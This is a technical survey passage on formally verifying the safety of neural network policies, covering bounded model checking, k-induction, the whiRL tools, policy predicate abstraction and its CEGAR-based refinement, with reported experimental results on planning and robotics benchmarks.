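These results probably understate what unrolling can do. The study used Z3 for all queries except the real-valued relaxations, so the BMC baseline apparently did not use a solver built for neural networks. The group's later experiments include nuXmv, an established model checker with more advanced algorithms.

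### From bounded checks to a proof

Even a fast BMC tool would not prove safety for unlimited time. *k-induction* closes this gap by adding a second kind of query. For some number k ≥ 1, it requires two results:

- **Base case.** No path of fewer than k steps leads from a start state to an unsafe state. These are the BMC queries for L = 0, …, k − 1.
- **Induction step.** No unsafe state can follow k safe states in a row. In other words, there is no solution to ¬φᵤ(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ ¬φᵤ(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬φᵤ(s_{k−1}) ∧ Step(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ φᵤ(s_k).

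Suppose both results hold but an unsafe path exists, and consider the first unsafe state on it. The base case implies that at least k steps lead up to this state. The k states just before it are all safe, which contradicts the induction step.

The method often fails because the induction step doesn't contain the start condition, so s₀ can be any safe state, including one that no execution reaches. For the cart with the start condition x ≥ 1 and y = 0, the induction step for k = 1 has the solution (1, 1), (0, 1). The policy is safe, but its safety is not *inductive*, because being in a safe state doesn't guarantee that the next state is safe.

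Increasing k does not help here. A failed forward move leaves the cart where it is, so it can stay in (1, 1) for any number of steps before moving to (0, 1). We can exclude such paths by requiring all states on a path to be different. This is sound because a shortest unsafe path never repeats a state. The longest remaining path is (3, 1), (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 1), and the induction step succeeds at k = 4. But on a track with 1,000 positions, the induction step would need k = 1,000, and therefore 1,000 copies of the network, just to rule out states the cart never reaches.

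It is much cheaper to give the solver more information about the reachable states. An *inductive invariant* is a condition I with the following properties:

- **Base case.** Every start state satisfies I.
- **Induction step.** If s satisfies I and Step(s, s′) is true, then s′ satisfies I.
- **Safety.** No state that satisfies I is unsafe.

Only the induction step involves the network, and it needs just one copy of the network. For the cart, "x ≥ 1 and y = 0" is an inductive invariant on a track of any length. In a planning task with finitely many states, every safe policy has an invariant, because the set of states it can reach is one. Finding an invariant short enough to write down is difficult.

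### whiRL: unrolling with Marabou

Eliyahu and colleagues built a bounded model checking (BMC) tool called whiRL for learned policies that manage computer systems. The user supplies the network, bounds on its inputs, the start condition, the possible transitions, the property and the number of steps k. whiRL joins k copies of the network into one larger network and passes the query to the neural network verifier Marabou.

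A state in whiRL is one input to the network. For example, the policy Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is three statistics for each of its last ten decisions, 30 numbers in all. After each decision, the three oldest numbers drop out and three new ones come in, so five successive states contain 42 separate numbers instead of 150. The new numbers depend on the rest of the network traffic, which makes the environment non-deterministic. If the environment's possible responses are too complicated to describe exactly, Eliyahu and colleagues over-approximate them, so a SAT answer may be a false alarm.

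The networks are small, with 48 neurons for Aurora, 384 for the video streaming policy Pensieve and 20 for DeepRM, which schedules jobs on a computer cluster. whiRL found violations in all three. For example, Aurora could lower its sending rate under excellent conditions, and DeepRM could rank starting a job above waiting when the cluster had no free resources to run it. Eliyahu and colleagues caution that they tested modified versions of these systems and that some of the originals have extra rules that override bad decisions.

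BMC left some properties of Aurora and Pensieve undecided. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) therefore added k-induction. Its tool, whiRL 2.0, alternates between BMC and induction queries. If BMC finds a violation, the property is false, and if the induction query returns UNSAT, the property is true. Otherwise the tool increases k by one and tries again until it runs out of time.

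One of the open questions was whether Aurora always eventually raises its rate if conditions stay excellent. whiRL 2.0 took a few seconds to prove that Aurora can't make two decisions in a row without doing so. The corresponding property for poor conditions, that Aurora eventually lowers its rate, required k = 5 and about 4.5 hours, even though five copies of Aurora's network have only 240 neurons in total. The open property of Pensieve took about 20 minutes with k = 1, assuming that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download.

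Aurora is a favourable case for k-induction because Amir and colleagues treat every state as a possible start state, so the unreachable states that caused trouble with the cart don't arise. The proofs don't show how well k-induction would work on a planning task whose safety depends on the start condition.

whiRL 2.0 can also search for what its developers call invariants. These are narrower than the condition I above. In one case, the tool repeatedly halves a range of values to find a limit on how much Aurora can cut its rate in a single decision under excellent conditions. Such a limit takes only seconds to compute, but it does not describe a set of states that the policy never leaves.

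The tool can also ignore inputs that the user considers irrelevant. Leaving out the inputs for available processors and memory revealed that when all the jobs in DeepRM's queue are identical, the policy always ranks starting the second job above waiting. The violations that whiRL had found were therefore DeepRM's normal behaviour in those situations.

### 780 robot policies

A larger experiment shows how solving time grows with the number of steps. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot. Each policy reads seven distance sensors and the angle and distance to the target, then chooses to move forward, turn left or turn right. The networks have two hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and every policy succeeded in at least 96 per cent of attempts during training.

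Three of the six properties concern single decisions that lead to a collision even though the robot could have turned away. The other three concern loops in which the robot keeps turning and never moves forward. Two steps are enough to detect a loop of alternating left and right turns. A full circle takes twelve steps, because each turn is 30 degrees. Since the policy has no memory and makes no random choices, a robot that returns to the same input will repeat the same turns forever. A finite unrolling can therefore prove that the robot will never reach its target.

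The sensors are also 30 degrees apart, so after a turn, six of the seven readings are the same as before, shifted by one place. Twelve distances, plus the angle and distance to the target, therefore determine all the inputs for a full circle. Without this overlap, the query would have 108 separate inputs.

Marabou usually answered the single-step queries within seconds and the two-step queries within minutes, but the twelve-step queries usually took a few hours. Of all 4,680 queries, 9.6 per cent reached the 12-hour limit. All of these were twelve-step queries, and they made up about 29 per cent of that group. Difficulty also varied with the training method. Marabou timed out on more than half of the twelve-step queries about policies trained with DDQN, one of the three methods, but on only about 13 per cent of those about policies trained with another, PPO, although the networks have the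 same structure.

In the planning experiments, BMC reached at most seven steps outside Racetrack, with policies that also had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Besides using Marabou, the robot queries had the advantages of a sequence of turns fixed in advance, overlapping inputs, and certain outcomes. A planning query usually has to leave the labels and outcomes open.

Only two of the 780 policies passed all six checks, and 752 failed at least one of the collision checks. Amir and colleagues reproduced some of the failures on a real robot. A faster search that follows the network's gradients found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, and it cannot prove that a policy has none. However, the checks treat every combination of sensor readings as possible, because a robot without a map may meet any arrangement of obstacles. Some of these failures might never occur in a known building.

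### Work in 2025 and 2026

Five years after whiRL, Marzari and colleagues still describe single-decision tools as the most mature. They say the effort required to model the environment over long periods is a major limit on multi-step verification. None of the multi-step methods in their comparison unrolls the network. *ROVER* (2025) checks how a Turtlebot 3 policy with 24 distance readings and five possible turning speeds behaves over time, but it treats the policy as a black box, so it can't use unrolling, which requires the network's weights.

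Other recent work learns invariants. In control theory, a barrier function is a form of inductive invariant: a function of the state that marks out a set the system never leaves. When one can't be written by hand, a second neural network can learn it from data. Marzari and colleagues point out that this only moves the problem, since a solver must then prove that the learned function has the required property. Most such methods address continuous systems, where tools can also compute sets of reachable states step by step.

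## How does policy predicate abstraction prove safety?

Policy predicate abstraction (PPA) builds an inductive invariant without guessing one or using a second neural network. It divides the states into groups, works out which groups the policy can move between, and collects every group that executions might reach from the start condition. If none of the collected groups contains an unsafe state, together they form an inductive invariant, and the policy is safe.

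### Grouping states by predicates

The groups come from predicate abstraction, a technique for verifying programs and protocols. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) described it for systems with too many states to list, including infinite-state systems. The user chooses a set P of predicates, which are constraints that are true or false in each state. All states that agree on every predicate form one *abstract state*. With m predicates there are at most 2^m abstract states, and usually fewer, because some combinations are contradictory. For example, no state satisfies x ≥ 5 but not x ≥ 3.

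The single predicate x ≤ 0 splits the cart's states into two abstract states. U contains the two states at the end of the track, and A contains the six states with x ≥ 1.

One abstract state has a transition to another if at least one state in the first has a transition to a state in the second. The abstraction therefore includes every behaviour of the original system, and possibly more.

Graf and Saidi computed these transitions with the theorem prover PVS. For each operator and each predicate, their tool tried to prove that the predicate is always true after the step, or always false. If it could prove neither, it allowed both values. A failed proof could therefore make the abstraction coarser, but never unsound. With p operators and m predicates, each abstract state requires up to 2·p·m + 1 proofs, and they considered a few thousand successor computations the practical limit. That was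 enough to verify a data transmission protocol developed by Philips, for which earlier proofs had needed handwritten invariants.

### Abstracting only what the policy does

Classical predicate abstraction can't prove the cart safe with any set of predicates, because the cart is not safe without its policy.

In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues therefore applied the technique to the policy-restricted state space. In PPA, a transition with label l leads from A to A′ only if some transition (s, l, s′) has s in A, s′ in A′ and π(s) = l. To find these transitions, a program has to solve the *abstract transition problem* for an operator (g, l, u) and two abstract states A and A′:

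Is there a state s in A such that s satisfies the guard g, the update u turns s into a state in A′, and the policy picks l in s?

An SMT solver can answer this question. For the successful forward move from A to U, the formula consists of

- x ≥ 1, because s lies in A;
- x ≥ 1, the guard;
- x′ = x − 1, the update;
- x′ ≤ 0, because the successor lies in U;
- the bounds 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 1;
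- the equations of the network, and f ≥ b.

Without the last item, this is the ordinary query of predicate abstraction. Unlike in bounded model checking, the network appears only once.

The definition also applies to policies that are not neural networks. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* builds the same abstraction for policies made of decision trees, using Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles.

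### Why a safe abstraction implies a safe policy

An abstract state counts as a start state if it contains at least one state that satisfies φ₀, and as unsafe if it contains at least one state that satisfies φᵤ. The abstraction is safe if no path leads from an abstract start state to an abstract unsafe state.

If the policy is unsafe, there is a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that the policy can take, where s₀ satisfies φ₀ and sₙ satisfies φᵤ. Let Aᵢ be the abstract state that contains sᵢ. By the definition of the abstraction, each step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ gives a transition from Aᵢ to Aᵢ₊₁. A₀ is an abstract start state and Aₙ is unsafe, so the abstraction is unsafe too. Hence, if the abstraction is safe, so is the policy.

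The converse fails because each abstract transition needs only one state to justify it, and the states that justify successive transitions need not lie on the same execution. One transition may enter an abstract state at s while the next leaves it from a different state t that no execution reaches. The result is a *spurious path*, which exists in the abstraction but matches no real execution.

PPA proves safety exactly when some Boolean combination of its predicates is an inductive invariant. If the abstraction is safe, the union of all reachable abstract states is such an invariant. Conversely, suppose a combination I of the predicates is an inductive invariant. Every abstract state then lies either entirely inside I or entirely outside it. The abstract start states lie inside I, and every transition that starts in I also ends there, so the search never leaves I and never reaches an unsafe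 state.

### Expanding an abstract state

The algorithm starts from the abstract start states and repeatedly *expands* an abstract state, which means finding all its successors. It handles one label l at a time:

1. *Selection test.* Does the policy pick l in any state of the abstract state? If not, the algorithm skips every operator with this label. In U, where x = 0, the forward output is 0 and the back output is at least 1, so both forward operators drop out at once.
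2. *Applicability test.* For each remaining operator, does its guard hold in any state of the abstract state? The query leaves out the network, so it is cheap.
3. *Policy-restricted applicability test.* Is there a single state in which the guard holds *and* the policy picks l? The two previous tests may have succeeded because of different states.
4. *Enumeration.* The algorithm lists the abstract states that might be successors.
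5. *Transition test.* For each candidate, the algorithm solves the abstract transition problem.

Enumeration can take a lot of computation, because there are up to 2^m candidate combinations of truth values. The algorithm first checks each predicate separately, much as Graf and Saidi did, to see whether the source state and the operator already determine its new value. For example, a failed forward move leaves x unchanged, so x ≤ 0 stays false and only one candidate remains. The algorithm tries both values for each remaining predicate and, after each choice, fills in any values that follow. Making x ≥ 5 true, for instance, also makes x ≥ 3 true. Each value filled in this way halves the number of candidates on that branch.

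The transition test has three stages. The solver first checks, without the network, whether any state in the source can reach the candidate with this operator. If none can, there is no transition, whatever the policy selects. If one can, the solver adds the network but treats the state variables as real numbers. The algorithm needs an exact answer over the integers only if this relaxed query also has a solution. The selection test and the policy-restricted applicability test also have a relaxed version that runs before the exact one.

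An exact abstraction requires only the exact transition test. The other tests can only rule out transitions that the exact test would reject anyway, so they are worthwhile if they save more time than they take. According to Vinzent and colleagues, the tests that don't involve the network never made performance worse. Selection and policy-restricted applicability tests could shorten the running time when there were many predicates, but usually lengthened it when there were few, because each abstract state then covers a large part of the state space. This makes every query about the network slow, and the tests seldom rule anything out.

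If the policy picks a label with no applicable operator, the abstraction has no transition for that state, consistent with the rule that a stuck policy counts as safe. The queries are much larger for a policy that can choose only applicable actions. Vinzent and Hoffmann added support for such policies in 2024.

### From real numbers back to integers

A *continuous relaxation* treats integer variables as real numbers so that Marabou can handle the query. If the relaxed query is UNSAT, the exact query is too, and a relaxed solution in which the integer variables all take integer values also solves the exact query. The successor state needs no separate check, because the updates have integer coefficients and so map integers to integers.

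In the cart query, the constraints x ≥ 1 and x − 1 ≤ 0 leave only x = 1. The forward output f is then y and the back output b is 1 − y, so f ≥ b holds whenever y ≥ 0.5. Marabou may return x = 1, y = 0.75. Since the cart cannot carry three quarters of a load, this solution does not show whether the exact query is satisfiable.

One option, called *activation-case fixing*, is to simplify the exact query using Marabou's bounds and then give it to Z3. Here the bounds show that both neurons are active, so Z3 gets the equations f = y and b = 1 − y and does not have to split into cases.

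*Branch and bound* avoids exact network queries by calling Marabou repeatedly. Whenever a variable v has a fractional value α, the procedure creates two new queries, one with v rounded down as its upper limit and one with v rounded up as its lower limit. For the cart these are:

- y ≤ 0. The forward output is 0 and the back output is 1, so there is no solution.
- y ≥ 1. The forward output is 1 and the back output is 0, so x = 1, y = 1 is a solution.

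The search stops when it finds an integer solution or when every branch has failed. It always finishes, because each split divides a finite range of integers into two smaller ones, and a variable with only one possible value cannot be fractional. The splits never remove an integer solution, because they exclude only values between two neighbouring integers. However, the number of branches can be very large in the worst case.

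The query therefore has a real solution, and the abstraction contains a transition from A to U. A is an abstract start state because it contains (1, 0), and U is unsafe, so the abstraction fails to prove the policy safe, even though the policy is safe. This failure comes from the predicate x ≤ 0, which puts (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the same abstract state, and not from the relaxation. The forward move from (1, 1) to (0, 1) exists, but an execution that starts with y = 0 never reaches (1, 1).

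Adding the predicate y ≤ 0 separates them. The only abstract start state is now the one with x ≥ 1 and y ≤ 0, which is the region we previously had to guess. The single-step queries have already shown that no decision leads out of this region, even over the real numbers. Every transition from this abstract state therefore leads back to it, which completes the proof.

A third option is to accept the relaxed answer and keep the transition. The abstraction may then include transitions that are not possible from any integer state, which can cause extra false alarms but cannot hide an unsafe path. In a 2021 predecessor restricted to deterministic actions and to Racetrack, Vinzent and colleagues found that the number of reachable abstract states was almost always the same as with exact tests. The difference was visible only for the smallest network and a set of 30 predicates. They suggest that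 the exact queries without the network help, because these queries removed some transitions that the relaxed network queries had allowed.

Only a version that sends every query to Z3 avoids the risk of rounding errors in Marabou, but it was too slow.

### The 2022 experiments

Vinzent and colleagues tested the method on the same four domains as bounded model checking.

| Domain | What the policy controls | Start states | Unsafe if |
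|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | the acceleration of a car on a 35 × 12 grid | 1,000 | the car has hit a wall |
| Blocksworld | a hand that stacks 6 or 8 blocks | 202 (6 blocks), 4,139 (8 blocks) | all the blocks are on the table |
| SlidingTiles | the tiles of an 8-puzzle | 4,900 | a certain tile is in a certain position |
| Transport | a truck, 15 packages and 10 locations | over 11.7 million | the truck crosses the bridge with more than one package |

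The Racetrack model checks for a collision only where a move ends, so a car that jumps over a wall counts as safe. In Blocksworld, the start condition allows a block to lie only on the table or on a block with a higher number. In SlidingTiles, the start condition divides the tiles into three groups and fixes their order within each group. These start conditions describe many start states in a short formula.

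The policies were also the same, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Vinzent and colleagues trained them with deep Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, rewarding them for reaching the goal and penalizing them for reaching unsafe states.

The experiment used a fixed scheme to choose predicates, each of which compares one variable with a constant, as in v ≥ c. The first predicate for a variable splits its range in half, and later ones split the halves again, until the predicates distinguish every value. At that point each abstract state contains a single state, and the abstraction is identical to the policy-restricted state space. In Blocksworld and SlidingTiles, the predicates for move costs came last, since costs matter least for safety. The experiment measured the time needed to build the reachable abstraction for predicate sets of increasing size.

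Each run again had a limit of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. Five configurations differed in how they carried out the transition test.

| Configuration | Relaxed test | Exact test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | Z3 | finished in only a few cases |
| Mar+Z3 | Marabou | Z3 | much better than Base, but still slow |
| Mar+Z3(Mar) | Marabou | Z3 with activation-case fixing | much faster on some tasks, including Racetrack |
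| BnB(Mar) | Marabou | branch and bound | the fastest exact configuration |
| Mar | Marabou | none | slightly faster than BnB(Mar), but may add transitions |

The largest gains came from not using Z3 to analyze the network at all. BnB(Mar) was only a little slower than Mar, so requiring integer solutions added little time. These comparisons used networks with at most 128 hidden neurons and do not show how the gap would change for larger ones.

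### Why more predicates can cost less

Adding a predicate need not increase the running time, even though the number of possible abstract states grows exponentially with the number of predicates. The cart example shows why. The table gives the number of abstract states that the search reaches, with and without the policy.

| Predicates | With the policy (PPA) | Without the policy |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 2 | 2 |
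| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 1 | 2 |
| x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 2, y ≤ 0 | 3 | 4 |

With one predicate, PPA reaches U through a spurious path. The predicate y ≤ 0 removes that path and leaves a single abstract state. The predicates x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2 then split this state into three, although no spurious paths remain.

The Blocksworld experiments followed the same pattern. The abstraction took the least computation with 40 per cent of the full predicate set on one task and 56 per cent on the other. In both cases, that set described everything except the move costs. Smaller sets allowed more spurious paths, and larger ones split each arrangement of blocks into many copies with different costs. Vinzent and colleagues saw similar behaviour in SlidingTiles.

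Small predicate sets also make each network query slower, although the cart example is too simple to show this. In Transport, verification with the smallest sets was extremely slow for this reason. More predicates mean more queries, but each covers a smaller region and is easier to answer.

A medium-sized predicate set did not require the least computation in every domain. On Racetrack, the number of reachable abstract states fell only when the set was large. The policy visits few of the possible states, but a coarse abstraction of its behaviour still covers most of them.

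The experiments also compared PPA with classical predicate abstraction, which ignores the policy and so needs no network queries. On Racetrack, PPA was slower for small and medium-sized predicate sets but faster for large ones. Fixing the policy and the start condition removes so many transitions that the search has far fewer abstract states to expand, which can save more time than the network queries take. The same effect appeared in Blocksworld and SlidingTiles. In Transport, the gap narrowed as the number of predicates increased.

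This does not mean that a learned policy is easier to verify than a system without one. Classical predicate abstraction checks a different property, namely whether the system is safe under *every* choice of actions. The networks were also small, and a larger network would make each query slower without necessarily reducing the number of reachable states. The saving also depends on the start condition. An abstraction built for all states at once could be reused for any start condition, but the search would then lose most of its advantage.

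In the 2021 study, Vinzent and colleagues increased the number of start states step by step to 1,000. After the first 100, the number of reachable abstract states and the running time rose only slightly, because most new start states fell into parts of the abstraction that the search had to explore anyway. Explicit enumeration saves work in this way only when an execution reaches a state already visited.

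### Which policies the method proved safe

The algorithm completes the graph even if it reaches an unsafe abstract state. It then checks for each abstract start state whether a path leads from it to an unsafe one. It can therefore prove part of the start condition safe even if the rest is not.

In Blocksworld, Vinzent and colleagues proved all abstract start states safe, and therefore the whole policy, once the predicate set contained every predicate except those about cost. No competing method in the study did this.

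In SlidingTiles, policy predicate abstraction proved 4,839 of the 4,900 abstract start states safe using the predicates other than cost, and many of these proofs used smaller predicate sets. For each of the other 61, the abstraction contains a path to an unsafe state, but that path may be spurious. Some of the paths could be real, since bounded model checking found a two-step accident for one of the 8-puzzle policies.

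A policy that soon gets stuck would be safe only because it reaches few states. Vinzent and colleagues report that their policies mostly pick applicable actions. The enumeration results support this, because enumeration followed the policies through so many states that it ran out of memory.

On Racetrack, policy predicate abstraction proved nothing until it used every predicate. With every predicate included, it no longer grouped states together, so it offered no advantage over explicit enumeration. Whether a car hits a wall depends on its exact position and speed, which probably explains why even slightly coarser groups of states caused false alarms. The results for Transport include running times but no safety proofs, and two of the three policies have an accident after a single step.

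The comparison slightly favours PPA because people who knew which variables matter for safety chose its predicates. Mazouni and colleagues consider this manual step the method's most important limitation and note that most of its optimizations apply only to ReLU networks. The scheme also covers only a small part of what predicates can express. For example, the cart's network picks forward exactly when x + y ≥ 2, which no single comparison between a variable and a constant can express. A year later, Vinzent and colleagues automated the choice of predicates.

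## How are the abstraction predicates found?

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) can find the predicates automatically by using false alarms. It starts with a very coarse abstraction and looks for an abstract path to an unsafe state. If no real execution matches that path, the path is a false alarm, and the point where the match fails suggests which predicates are missing. Clarke and colleagues introduced CEGAR for model checking in 2000, and Vinzent and colleagues adapted it to PPA in 2023.

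### The loop

Each round consists of three steps:

1. Search the abstraction for a path from an abstract start state to an unsafe one. If there is none, the policy is safe.
2. If there is one, check whether the policy can follow it from a real start state. If so, the policy is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, add predicates and return to step 1.

The user supplies no predicates, and the loop starts with a single abstract state that contains all the states of the task. For the cart with the start condition x ≥ 1 and y = 0, this abstract state is both a start state and unsafe, so the first abstract unsafe path has no steps. None of the cart's start states is unsafe, so the path is spurious, and the loop adds the unsafety condition x ≤ 0 as a predicate. This gives the abstract states A (x ≥ 1) and U (x ≤ 0) from the previous section, and the spurious path from A to U.

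### Two causes of spurious paths

In ordinary predicate abstraction, a path is spurious only if the system cannot follow it. Suppose the cart can start only in (3, 0). The abstraction still contains a forward transition from A to U, because (1, 1) lies in A. But a forward move from (3, 0) ends at x = 2 at best, so no policy could make the cart follow this path.

A path that the system can follow is still spurious if the policy would not take it. Vinzent and colleagues call this *policy-induced* spuriousness. Under the original start condition, the cart may start in (1, 0), where moving forward would take it to (0, 0), but the policy chooses to move back. The abstract transition exists only because the policy chooses to move forward in (1, 1), which is therefore called the *witness* of the transition.

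Removing it precisely would require a predicate that describes the policy's decision boundary, which separates the states where the policy picks forward from those where it doesn't. One could use "the policy picks forward" itself as a predicate, but Vinzent and Hoffmann did not. Their *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, a 2022 workshop version of the work, explains that each such predicate would add another copy of the network to the queries for abstract transitions, and queries with several copies quickly become infeasible. Their method instead approximates the boundary with comparisons between one variable and a constant.

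### The transition check

The refinement algorithm takes the first abstract state of the path and the sequence of operators along it. It ignores the other abstract states because several abstract paths may share the same operator sequence, and one refinement can then handle all of them.

The algorithm first leaves out the policy and uses Z3 to check whether some start state in the first abstract state allows the first operator, then the first two, and so on. Finally, it checks whether the whole sequence can end in an unsafe state. These queries take little compute because they don't include the network.

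If one of them fails, the cause is a constraint φ, either an operator's guard or the unsafety condition, that cannot hold at that point. Adding φ as a predicate is often not enough, because the abstraction also has to track whether φ will hold later on the path. The algorithm therefore computes *weakest preconditions*. The weakest precondition of φ for an update is the condition that must hold before the update so that φ holds afterwards. The algorithm computes it by replacing each variable in φ with the expression the update assigns to it. For x ≤ 0 and the update x := x − 1, this gives x − 1 ≤ 0, or x ≤ 1. The algorithm repeats this step back to the start of the path and adds all the resulting conditions as predicates.

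The cart that starts only in (3, 0) needs five rounds:

| Round | Predicates so far | Unsafe path in the abstraction | Why it is spurious | New predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no steps | the start state is not unsafe | x ≤ 0 |
| 2 | x ≤ 0 | forward | the cart only gets to x = 2 | x ≤ 1 |
| 3 | x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 | forward, forward | the cart only gets to x = 1 | x ≤ 2 |
| 4 | x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 2 | forward, forward, forward | the policy picks back in (1, 0) | y < 1 |
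| 5 | all four | none | – | – |

The predicates x ≤ 0 and y < 1 would have been enough for a proof, so the loop does not necessarily find a smallest set. When the system cannot follow a path, the loop could also add the weakest preconditions of the guards along it, which would remove that path in one round. In preliminary experiments, Vinzent and Hoffmann found that this added too many irrelevant predicates and made the method much slower.

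### The policy check

If the system can follow the whole sequence of operators, Z3 returns one concrete path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The algorithm then runs the network on each state before the last. If the network always picks the label of the next operator, the path is a real accident. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the first state sᵢ where the network picks a different label and chooses new predicates by one of two methods:

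- *Concretization exclusion* separates sᵢ from every other state. For each variable v, it adds the predicates v ≤ sᵢ(v) − 1 and v ≥ sᵢ(v) + 1, where sᵢ(v) is the value of v in sᵢ.
- *Witness splitting* separates sᵢ only from the witness w of the abstract transition. It adds v < w(v) for each variable whose value is smaller in sᵢ than in w, and v > w(v) for each variable whose value is larger.

Both methods also add the weakest preconditions of these predicates along the path that leads to sᵢ.

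This is enough to complete the proof for the original start condition. The concrete path runs from (1, 0) to (0, 0), and the witness is (1, 1). The states (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ only in y, so witness splitting adds the single predicate y < 1, which divides A into the three start states and the three states with a load. For integers, y < 1 means the same as y ≤ 0, so the loop produces the predicate that completed the proof in the previous section.

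Concretization exclusion adds x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 1 for the same path. (It also produces x ≤ 0, which is already a predicate, and y ≤ −1, which is never true.) The policy can again be proved safe, but the proof uses one more predicate. The difference can be much larger in tasks with many variables, because concretization exclusion adds up to two predicates for every variable, even if the variable has the same value in both states.

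Like the hand-chosen predicates, these comparisons with constants can approximate the decision boundary poorly. For the cart, y < 1 matches the boundary x + y ≥ 2 only at x = 1, the only position that matters for safety. Suppose instead that two variables each range from 0 to 99 and the boundary is x + y ≥ 100. Separating the two sides completely would take 99 comparisons for each variable, but only one predicate on the sum.

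### Why checking one concrete path is enough

The policy check can miss a real accident, because another start state may lead to an unsafe state through the same operators. Suppose the cart may start with or without a load, so that the start condition is only x ≥ 1. For the path from A to U, Z3 may return the start state (1, 0), where the policy picks back. The loop then treats the path as spurious, although the cart can crash from (1, 1).

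An exact check would have to determine whether the policy follows the operators from at least one start state. That query needs a copy of the network for every step, as in bounded model checking. But omitting this check only delays the result. Witness splitting adds y < 1, which puts (1, 0) and (1, 1) in different abstract states. In the next round, the search finds an unsafe path that starts in the abstract state with x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. There, (1, 1) is the only start state from which one forward move reaches x ≤ 0, so Z3 has to return it, and the policy check confirms the accident.

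Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always finishes with a correct answer. The main step shows that every refinement separates at least two states that the abstraction had grouped together. Suppose refinement adds a predicate φ because of the state sᵢ. By construction, φ has different truth values in sᵢ and in the witness wᵢ at that point on the abstract path. Each earlier transition on the path has a witness wⱼ, whose successor lies in the same abstract state as the next witness wⱼ₊₁.

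If the new predicates separate one of these successors from the next witness, they split an abstract state. Otherwise, φ has the same value in the successor of wᵢ₋₁ as in wᵢ, so the weakest precondition of φ has this value in wᵢ₋₁. Repeating the argument back to the start shows that the earliest weakest precondition has this value in w₀. The same calculation along the concrete path gives it the opposite value in s₀. The new predicates therefore split the abstract state that contained both s₀ and w₀.

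Each refinement therefore increases the number of non-empty abstract states by at least one. The cart has eight states and the loop begins with one abstract state, so at most seven refinements are possible. The argument requires a finite number of states, and it doesn't guarantee that the loop will finish in a reasonable time.

### Making each round faster

The loop must rebuild the abstraction in every round, which requires especially heavy computation in the early rounds, when there are few predicates. Vinzent and colleagues reduce this computation in two ways.

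Their most effective improvement is to stop the search as soon as it finds an unsafe path, and to guide it to find one early. The search always expands the abstract state that seems closest to an unsafe one. It measures closeness by the *Hamming distance*, the number of predicates whose values differ from those the unsafety condition requires. For the cart, x ≤ 0 requires the predicates x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2 all to be true and does not restrict y. Abstract states with x = 3, x = 2 and x = 1 therefore have distances 3, 2 and 1. A misleading distance can slow the search but cannot cause a false proof, because the algorithm declares a policy safe only after exploring every reachable abstract state.

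Without this guidance, witness splitting decided seven fewer policies. For one policy that stacks eight blocks, guidance cut the time from about eight hours to less than three minutes. Guidance made no difference in Transport. The unsafety condition there is a single flag that becomes true when an overloaded truck crosses the bridge, so all abstract states in which the flag is false look equally far from unsafe.

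The loop also reuses results from earlier rounds. A transition that is impossible between two abstract states remains impossible between any smaller parts of them. If a transition exists, its witness and the witness's successor still prove a transition between the parts that contain them. For example, after the cart's loop adds y < 1, the move from (1, 1) to (0, 1) still proves a transition between the two abstract states with a load, so the solver doesn't have to find it again. Reuse made 17 of the 20 decided runs faster, though often only slightly. One run took about 8 hours with reuse and 5.6 hours without. Reuse changes which witnesses the loop uses, and therefore which predicates it adds.

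### How many policies the loop decided

Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on 27 policies. They kept the time and memory limits from 2022 but left out Racetrack. The table shows the results for witness splitting.

| Task | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Undecided | Predicates in decided runs | Longest decided run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19–29 | 7.0 hours |
| 6 blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 34–42 | 1.6 hours |
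| 8 blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 | 63–64 | 8.1 hours |
| 8-puzzle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50–128 | 11.7 hours |
| Transport | 0 | 3 | 0 | 12–39 | 64 seconds |

In total, the method proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe. Concretization exclusion decided only 17 policies, and witness splitting decided all of those too. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 of the 17, mostly easy ones, because it quickly separates enough states to settle a small task.

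Vinzent and colleagues put the practical limit at around 80 predicates. The two runs that went far beyond it, with 123 and 128 predicates, each took more than 11 hours. But for one policy with eight blocks and 64 neurons per layer, the early rounds were so slow that the loop had collected only 21 predicates after 12 hours.

The loop usually needed only part of the full predicate set. In runs with six or eight blocks that reached a verdict, it used between 28 and 44 per cent of the set. For the two 8-puzzle policies it proved safe, it needed 90 and 93 per cent, which left little of the original grouping.

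Most refinements dealt with paths that the system could not follow, as expected when the loop starts without any predicates. In Transport, however, 20 of the 22 rounds for the policy with 32 neurons per layer dealt with policy-induced spuriousness, although the accident takes only one step. Vinzent and colleagues suggest that the loop was trying one start state after another until it found one where the policy causes the accident.

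In a 2024 rerun on the same kind of processor, Vinzent and Hoffmann decided whether most of these policies were safe in less time. One policy with six blocks took 10 minutes instead of 99. But the rerun did not decide the 8-puzzle policy that had taken 11.7 hours. They also found that one 8-puzzle policy that is safe in the original sense becomes unsafe when restricted to executable actions. At least one of the 14 safe policies is therefore safe only because it gets stuck.

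### Comparison with the model checker nuXmv

Vinzent and colleagues also translated the tasks and policies into the input language of the model checker nuXmv and ran six of its algorithms: bounded model checking and five that can also prove safety. The five included IC3, which builds an inductive invariant step by step, and two kinds of predicate abstraction with their own CEGAR loops.

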